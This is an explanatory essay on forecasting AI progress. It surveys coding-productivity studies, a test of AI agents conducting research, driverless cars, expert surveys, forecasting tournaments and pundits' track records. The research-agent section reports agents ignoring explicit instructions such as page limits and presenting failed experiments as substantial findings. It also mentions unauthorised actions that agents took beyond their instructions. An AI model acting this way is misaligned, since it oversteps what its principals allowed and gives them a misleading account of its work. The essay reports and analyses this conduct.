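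Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with further use, as one would expect if people need time to learn a tool. However, the models also improved during those months, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. Adoption raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. METR's first trial had also used mature projects.

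Much of the burden fell on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI tools reviewed 84%, up from 19%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which counts against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would miss security holes or code that is hard to maintain.

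The company is also a favourable case because it did not limit AI spending. The monthly cost of its main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the effect of AI on later stages of software development, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools. The effect of using all the types of tool they studied, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, shrank at almost every stage between writing code and releasing software.

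| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value below 1 means each is of limited use without the other.

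In a simple version of their model, output *Y* depends on the amount of code *X* and the human effort at the next stage *H*. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weight on the two inputs, *Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3). If *X* and *H* both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Output can grow further only if people do more of the next stage or AI begins to do it for them.

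This model fits the results well, but the number of releases is an imperfect measure of finished work. A team that releases a new version every month could put twice as much work into each one without releasing more often. The researchers therefore also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the developers in He and colleagues' study might spend extra effort.

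Both studies suggest that people have become the slowest part of the process, not that the models cannot write code. The delay appears to come partly from slow adaptation and partly from unreliable code, since fewer people would need to review the code if companies could trust it without reading it.

### Research projects

Writing code is also only one part of scientific research. To test the rest, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found two teams that had written papers on AI but not yet made them public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each team's research question, six days, $3,000 of access to the model and further computing power for experiments. Each team then graded the agent's paper on its question as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

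The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data, the dense writing and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

The agents proposed ideas similar to those of the human researchers, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and then presented the failures as substantial findings. Within ten hours, both agents gave up their most ambitious aims. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions, including limits on paper length.

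Many of these failures look more like poor judgement than bad luck. Nearly all of them recurred in a second test on one of the questions, which used GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. Ignoring a page limit is a different kind of failure, since an agent that can plan an experiment can surely count pages. Commentators cite the unauthorised actions that agents took during 2026 as evidence of both poor reliability, because the agents overstepped their instructions, and high capability, because some of the actions required considerable skill.

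Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on their questions, and no human researcher tried to answer them in six days, so the study can't show how much worse the agents did than a person would have with the same deadline. Kirgis and colleagues have released the material for one of the two papers so that other experts can judge it. Outside checks are also welcome because Kapoor and Narayanan both worked on the study, and its result suits their essay's argument.

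The result still matters for forecasts of rapid acceleration, many of which assume that researchers will soon hand whole projects to agents. In mid-2026, an agent could speed up the experiments, but a person still had to decide which experiments were worth doing and when to abandon an idea.

### Driverless cars

The same dispute has gone on longer over driverless cars. Google began its project in 2009, and three prominent predictions have since missed their deadlines. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use the company's cars within five years. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

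Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work on driver assistance for five years, said in his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that each additional "nine" of reliability takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. An impressive demonstration can therefore come near the beginning of the work. Rabanser and colleagues expect agents to improve in much the same way.

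Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By 2025 it provided hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities. Brin's prediction was wrong by about three years in Phoenix and by much longer in most of the world. Anyone who had concluded from the missed dates that the technology would never work was also wrong.

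Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

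The researchers worked for Waymo, and the serious-injury figure depends on a handful of crashes. The comparison can't show how the cars affect the risk of death, because Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, more than the cars had covered. It also applies only to the places and conditions in which Waymo chose to operate, with remote staff available to advise the cars in ambiguous situations. A car that is safer than people under those conditions may still be unable to drive everywhere people can.

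One serious mistake can also set a company back further than its average record would suggest. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi service in 2024.

The precedent of self-driving cars supports forecasts of long delays between a good demonstration and a dependable product, especially where mistakes are dangerous. It supports them less well for office work, where mistakes are rarely fatal and a company can give millions of users a better model in a day without having to build cars. But driving is one job with fairly stable rules, and a general-purpose agent would have to become reliable at thousands of jobs.

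## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

The missed dates for driverless cars came from a few prominent people. Several organisations have surveyed hundreds of experts about AGI, which should make the results depend less on any one person's enthusiasm. The surveys' median dates still range from 2028 to 2116, largely because their questions differed. Forecasting tournaments on nearer events are a better test of accuracy, because many of their questions now have answers.

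### Whether present methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. About two thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and a fifth of all respondents were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI.

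This is close to the ceiling claim, but the answer depends on what a respondent counted as scaling. Someone who expected larger networks to fall short, but reinforcement learning and better memory to make up the difference, could reasonably have chosen "unlikely". Much of the progress since then has come from such methods. The question also had no deadline or resolution criteria, so nobody can score the answers.

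Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% those on AI with a physical body. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% represents roughly 110 to 200 people. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic. Gary Marcus would agree, though it is unclear what "half symbolic" would mean for a system like Claude Code.

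### When experts expect AGI

Most other surveys ask for a date and leave the method open.

| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2012–13 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 |
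| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |

The oldest of these figures comes from a short questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom sent to four groups of experts and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median forecast has hardly changed since, even though the survey predates LLMs. But later surveys have generally been about a higher level of ability, so experts probably now expect any given level to be reached at an earlier date than they did then.

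*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the largest survey, in which AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When they were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Both questions were about what would be feasible, so slow adoption can't explain the difference.

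The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Such expert medians are very rough guides, because they can move this far in a year, or by decades when the question is worded differently.

Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might be biased towards alarm. The article mainly discussed estimates of human extinction, but the predicted dates would also be biased if people who expected dramatic change were more likely to reply.

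The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and about 60 superforecasters, who were selected for a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that panel members take more care than most survey respondents, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three questionnaires.

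The panel's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A single occupation that is hard to automate could delay AGI by this standard for years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

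People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (0.8 × 0.5). That chance would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, which would be in the late 2050s by linear interpolation between the panel's figures. The 80% also shows that most of these experts do not believe every kind of AI will permanently fall short of AGI, though they could still agree with AAAI's respondents that current methods will not be enough.

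The panel expects large effects on society before then. On the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity, and another 35% that it would rank higher, with agriculture or even the rise of humans. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, so the first outcome would be compatible with their essay.

In an earlier question to the same panel, the Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would later choose each as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts expected 23% to choose rapid progress, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that an expert could be sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and equally sure that those panelists would be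 wrong. The Institute corrected its report. A reader defended asking people to predict others' answers, which researchers do to encourage honesty, but the answers are still not probabilities of the event. The 2026 question on AGI avoids the problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

Metaculus forecasts for AGI have moved both earlier and later. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2020 Metaculus forecasters thought AGI was about 50 years away, and that by the end of 2024 they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2031. By July 2026 the median had slipped to October 2032, still more than six years away, although METR's 50% time horizons had grown more than tenfold in the meantime.

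About 1,900 people had forecast on that question, and a similar number on one about "weakly general" AI, where the median was four years earlier. The question with the later median requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a model car, which 80,000 Hours points out may make the test harder than remote office work. The test is too easy in another respect, because it does not require a system to work independently on long projects or produce new scientific insights. Metaculus also attracts people unusually interested in AI, who may expect faster progress than other well-informed people.

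### Predictions made in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, who made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Most of the questions were about threats to humanity, but some were about AI test scores over the next few years.

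In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the 38 of its tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
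| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. Their Brier scores, the squared errors of these probabilities, were (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 for the experts. Both groups did very badly, since the worst possible score is 1 and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

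The Brier scores make the two forecasts look more alike than they were. The experts had given the event a probability of 8.6%, which was 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should therefore have favoured the experts by 79 to 21 once the event happened.

Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, but this greatly overstates the evidence. Faster progress in LLMs pushed up all four results, so a group that underestimated one was likely to underestimate the others. The domain experts were also more accurate on AI partly because they were more optimistic and progress was fast. They were more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology too, but there it made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50,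 but it cost $7.50.

Across all the resolved questions, experts working within their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical expert or superforecaster did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the medians did not beat the trend formula. This is a reason to start forecasts of AI test scores from the measured trend and to depart from it only with a good argument.

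Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in other contests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a series that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI scores on tests such as MATH were near the top of the range that forecasters had thought possible. Predictions by Steinhardt and the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, while those by superforecasters on another site, Hypermind, were the furthest off. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers had adjusted their forecasts, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

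### Test scores and everything else

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on Metaculus with 111 questions about AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. The crowd had underestimated AI test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts as a whole showed no bias.

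Prieto gives reasons to be cautious about concluding that AI does better on tests than in the world. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT or soon after it. Despite prize money, the forecasts did only slightly better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

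Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked for predictions about the following year. Most of the 421 participants came through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so this group expected much faster progress than most experts in the surveys above. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

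This table combines their forecasts with those from the other contests.

| What people forecast | Contest | Median forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test scores** | | | | |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 tournament | 2.3% and 8.6% chance | Happened | Too low |
| Machine-learning tests | Metaculus, 2019–23 | Various | Various | Too low |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | AI Digest, 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
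| FrontierMath | AI Digest, 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | AI Digest, 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | AI Digest, 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | AI Digest, 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Institute's panel, for 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| **Revenue and other measures** | | | | |
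| Computing power and papers | Metaculus, 2019–23 | Various | Various | Too high |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | AI Digest, 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | AI Digest, 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

The AI Digest's participants predicted test scores much more accurately than the 2022 forecasters, perhaps because they were forecasting only one year ahead and could see how quickly scores had been rising. Flaws in the benchmark may also partly explain their one overestimate. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500, so a model that solved every problem properly might have scored below 88%.

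Participants' largest error was on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Revenue growth is some evidence that customers found the systems useful, but it doesn't measure how much of the customers' work the systems did or how reliably they did it.

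Participants could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five tests, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it, so participants' uncertainty was roughly right. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

Survey participants also estimated the chance that, in 2025, OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' abilities in three areas that could cause serious harm. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, about what participants would have got by answering 50% every time. OpenAI decides its own ratings, so these were partly forecasts of how the company would behave.

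### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

Experts have continued to underestimate test scores since then. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

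A forecast for the end of 2030 came true about five years early, but on a set of only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the forecast for 2026 was equivalent to about two. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. The panel underestimated progress, but only by a few problems, and the gap looks larger in percentages because the set is so small.

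In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The record was then about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth expected by December had already happened.

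Those forecasts now look too low. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon was about a working week, so the panel could be right only if the model's 80% horizon were less than about a tenth as long. That would be unusual, though the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was that low.

The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. In 2022, by contrast, the superforecasters were the more cautious group. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from the Mythos Preview figure, it would pass eight hours in about five and a half months. The experts put AGI about 20 years later than reliable day-long software work, so many of them evidently don't see METR's measure as a close guide to AGI.

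### From short-range accuracy to AGI dates

So far, people who predicted recent events well don't seem to agree about AGI. If they did, their shared view would deserve extra weight. In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate on the five tests than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

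Epoch AI suggests that one reason is that two forecasters can expect the same test scores but disagree about what those scores mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, predicted dates for AGI that were decades apart. Much of their disagreement was about whether tests are a good measure of progress towards AGI, so the test results gave little indication of which of them was right.

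Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range forecasts had almost no correlation with how likely they thought it was that AI or another threat would cause human extinction. This is only indirect evidence about AGI dates, because a person can expect AGI soon and still think it will be safe.

The superforecasters' errors in 2022 are a reason to give less weight to their AGI forecasts from that time. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 of them put the chance of AGI by 2048 at 25%, using Metaculus's definition. The superforecasters on the Institute's 2026 panel implied a chance of about 40% by 2047, under a definition that is stricter about professional work. They seem to have learned from events, so their current forecasts deserve more weight than their old ones.

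Another difficulty is that forecasts of AGI often look 10 or 25 years ahead, and nobody has a tested record on AI over such periods. Prieto looked at shorter periods and found that Metaculus's forecasts were no worse at around two years than at less than one.

On one question about AGI itself, participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Superforecasters said 1% and domain experts 9%, although only five domain experts answered. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to one, if he doesn't. It will therefore probably provide little evidence about which group forecast better.

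*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on events 6 to 24 months away, to find out which kinds of forecaster to trust about later events. Such tournaments would be more useful if they had fewer questions about test scores and more about work, such as the share of freelance projects that agents can complete to a client's satisfaction. Forecasters like Lifland and Erdil are more likely to disagree about those results, so the outcomes would be better evidence of whose AGI date to believe.

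## The records of named forecasters, sceptical and optimistic

Tournaments give everyone the same questions, fixed in advance, but public commentators choose their own wording and deadlines, and often choose afterwards which predictions to mention. To judge a commentator's record fairly, a reader needs the exact words of each prediction, its date and deadline, the outcome, who judged it, and some idea of how likely other people thought that outcome was.

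### Marcus's yearly lists

In March 2024 Gary Marcus posted seven predictions for the year. He expected seven to ten models as good as GPT-4, no massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one), price wars, little lasting advantage for any company, no robust solution to hallucinations, modest lasting adoption by businesses, and modest profits split among seven to ten firms. At the end of the year he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released.

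A useful way to check such a list is to compare each prediction with its opposite and ask which describes the year better. Marcus was clearly right to predict "no robust solution to hallucinations", since nobody found one. For "seven to ten models", the opposite fits better, because Epoch AI's data on training compute suggest there were about 20 models of GPT-4's scale, from more than ten companies. Marcus correctly predicted that such models would become common, but he underestimated their number.

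Inverting a prediction also shows when its meaning is unclear. OpenAI released nothing called GPT-5 in 2024, but it introduced reasoning models, which were far better at mathematics and programming. Marcus was right if the prediction was about GPT-5 and probably wrong if it was about any massive advance. "Modest lasting adoption" could mean that few companies would adopt AI, or that many would try it and few would keep it. Nobody could have checked the second meaning by the end of the year. A strict grader could reasonably give Marcus three or four out of seven, and a generous one five or six.

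Marcus's prediction that GPT-5 would not appear in 2024 was one of his most informative. In January 2024, one prediction market put the chance of it appearing before 2025 at 76%. If Marcus put the chance at 20%, then its absence was more than three times as likely on his view as on the market's (80% against 24%). He earned much less credit for predicting that hallucinations would not be cured that year, because few people expected a cure.

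Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. A year later he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. That rate, 94%, is about what "high confidence" should mean, but he graded the predictions himself and had not given probabilities.

Many of these predictions were safe. Nine of the 17 were that something already happening would continue, such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits or weak regulation in the United States. Another safe prediction was that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year. Others lacked a threshold. For example, Marcus expected agents to be "far from reliable", which fits the Princeton reliability measurements, but did not say how reliable an agent would have to be to prove him wrong.

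Two predictions on the list were more informative because prominent people disagreed with them or because they included a number. Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, while Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of that year. Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions* judged this prediction correct and credited AI with solving perhaps one of the tasks, the one on reading comprehension.

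Marcus predicted with medium confidence that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced at the end of March 2026 that it had raised $122 billion. Marcus had earlier made a similar mistake by doubting that OpenAI would get another large round of funding, and in his review of 2024 he admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors".

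Marcus suggested, with low confidence, that 2025 might pass without a "GPT-5 level" model, meaning a huge leap in every area, as judged by community consensus. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. Marcus called it underwhelming, but it scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index. He had not said how to measure community consensus, so people could still disagree about whether his prediction was right.

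His first prediction for 2026 was that AGI would not arrive that year or the next. He expected household robots to remain mostly demonstrations and AI to become an issue in the American midterm elections. He also predicted that people would look back on 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble, although valuations might "go up before they fall". Because of that qualification, a rise in prices by any particular date could not refute the prediction.

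Marcus expected to do worse with this list than with the previous one, because he thought researchers had become more open to new ideas, which made the field harder to predict. Commentators rarely lower expectations of their own accuracy after a year of results they consider near-perfect, and it counts in his favour that he did.

### Two thousand claims scored by chatbots

A few selected statements can make Marcus look prescient or foolish. Scoring everything he wrote avoids this problem. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, a programmer posting as davegoldblatt (2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to extract every testable claim from 474 posts Marcus had published since May 2022. The models found 2,218 claims and scored them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026.

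The overall result was that Marcus had been right more often than wrong on checkable claims and had done best on specific technical criticisms. In a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, davegoldblatt added that the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble.

Readers in the same discussion found that many of the "supported" claims were hardly predictions, such as the claims that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand and that LaMDA, a Google chatbot, was not sentient. If every claim counts equally, dozens of such remarks can outweigh a wrong forecast about the whole industry.

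It is also hard to check how the models reached their verdicts. ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with documents from AI companies, a questionable source for judging criticisms of those companies. Claude relied on its own judgement and recorded no sources. No person verified the results. When a reader asked why Claude had accepted a claim that the names of Tesla's driving software might cause deaths, davegoldblatt could point to real investigations, but not to anything in the dataset. He agreed that it was closer to "a structured first draft than a final verdict".

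The method is also circular, because language models scored claims about how unreliable language models are. If Marcus is right about hallucinations, a chatbot's favourable score is weak evidence for his claims about them.

The dataset is more useful as a record of what Marcus wrote about and when. According to davegoldblatt, the evidence was most strongly against Marcus's claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, yet he made them more and more often.

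### Forecasts that AI had stopped improving

Ed Zitron, a technology columnist and one of the most widely quoted critics of AI, went much further than Marcus. In the summer of 2024 he wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked" and could not do much more than it was already doing. The Hacker News commenter simianwords quotes another passage from that year, in which Zitron saw no signs that the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, could do significantly more.

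This is an extreme form of the ceiling claim because it puts the ceiling near AI's 2024 level, not just somewhere below human ability. That makes it easy to test, and the growth in METR's time horizons since GPT-4 refutes it. Zitron also wrote that the technology wasn't getting much more efficient, but The Argument estimates that GPT-4-level performance had become about a thousand times cheaper by 2026.

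The programmer and blogger Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), looked at a wider range of Zitron's predictions. To avoid choosing only the worst ones, he asked ChatGPT for a list without telling it to favour right or wrong predictions. He then read the posts it linked to and removed predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that nobody could test or that were bound to come true.

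Luu found that almost all of Zitron's predictions that had resolved were wrong. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron also thought Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company should fire its chief executive, but Gemini had 750 million users by the deadline.

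Another critic listed among Zitron's failures a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had actually written that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu left this prediction out and gave Zitron no credit for it, because a company that spends more than it earns nearly always has to do one or the other.

Luu's review is openly hostile to Zitron, and Luu, its only grader, warns that it almost certainly contains errors. He corrected one after a reader pointed out that Zitron had probably been writing about GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. But readers can check the revenue and user figures without trusting Luu's opinion of Zitron.

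Zitron could still be right that some AI companies will fail. The Argument cites an Epoch AI analysis that found OpenAI earned more from GPT-5 than the model cost to run, but not enough to pay for its development before a newer model replaced it. A bankruptcy would be poor evidence of a ceiling, because the models would still exist and other companies could run them. It would support the pace claim only if it left the industry with much less money for research.

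Zitron's reasons have changed more than his conclusion. In 2024 he quoted companies that reported no revenue from AI and argued that developers would run out of money unless their models improved greatly. The Argument accepts that this was reasonable at the time, but the models did improve and businesses began to pay for them. By 2026 Zitron was alleging instead that OpenAI and Anthropic had misreported their revenue.

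Luu thinks Zitron closely resembles Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who expects technology to advance at an ever faster rate. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medical progress would add more than a year to people's remaining lifespan every year, so that they could in principle live indefinitely. By 2016 he had postponed the date from 2011 to 2029. Zitron has likewise announced the end of the AI boom several times. In Luu's view, both men use numbers to make their arguments look rigorous, although the numbers often don't support the conclusions.

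Zitron eventually wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time". Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been* notes that the wrong predictions in Luu's list run until November 2025, and that most of the later predictions can't be tested or are not yet due. So the list can't show whether Zitron has become more accurate or just harder to check.

### Predictions of human-level AI within a year or two

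Optimists about AI also did badly when they gave short deadlines. *2025 in AI predictions*, by Jessica Taylor, evaluated 12 predictions about 2025. She judged Marcus's prediction about the ten tasks correct and one about training methods partly correct. She rated the other ten false, mostly false or likely false, and nearly all of those were too optimistic. This table gives six of them, with her verdicts.

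| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Victor Taelin, 2024 | His company has AGI, defined as proving theorems in a proof assistant as well as he can | End of 2025 | False |
| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics | End of 2025 | False |
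| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | False in the relevant sense |
| @kimmonismus, 2025 | An improved version of the agent Manus replaces half of white-collar jobs | Six months | False |
| Miles Brundage, 2025 | AI capable of causing billions in damage or hundreds of deaths | End of 2025 | Likely false |

Taylor calls her collection a convenience sample, so these verdicts don't show that optimists in general are wrong five times out of six. She points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. Someone who expected steady, unremarkable progress in 2025 would have been less likely to say so publicly.

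Taelin's prediction was wrong, but it was the easiest to score, because he defined AGI and offered to bet up to $100,000 on it. Musk, who offered no test, predicted in 2025 that "digital superintelligence", smarter than any human at anything, would arrive either that year or "next year for sure". This deadline was a year later than his previous one, and the standard was higher. In late 2026 AI was still far from that standard, since the best agent had completed only about 16% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

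Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not specify whose code he meant or how to measure it. If AI wrote all the extra lines of code that Demirer and colleagues measured, it wrote about 94% of those developers' code (16.3/17.3), although they released only 30% more software. Amodei could cite the 94% to support his prediction, while a sceptic could cite the 30% against it. Taylor reasonably rejects the number of lines as a relevant measure, but this rule would have been more useful if it had been set before the deadline.

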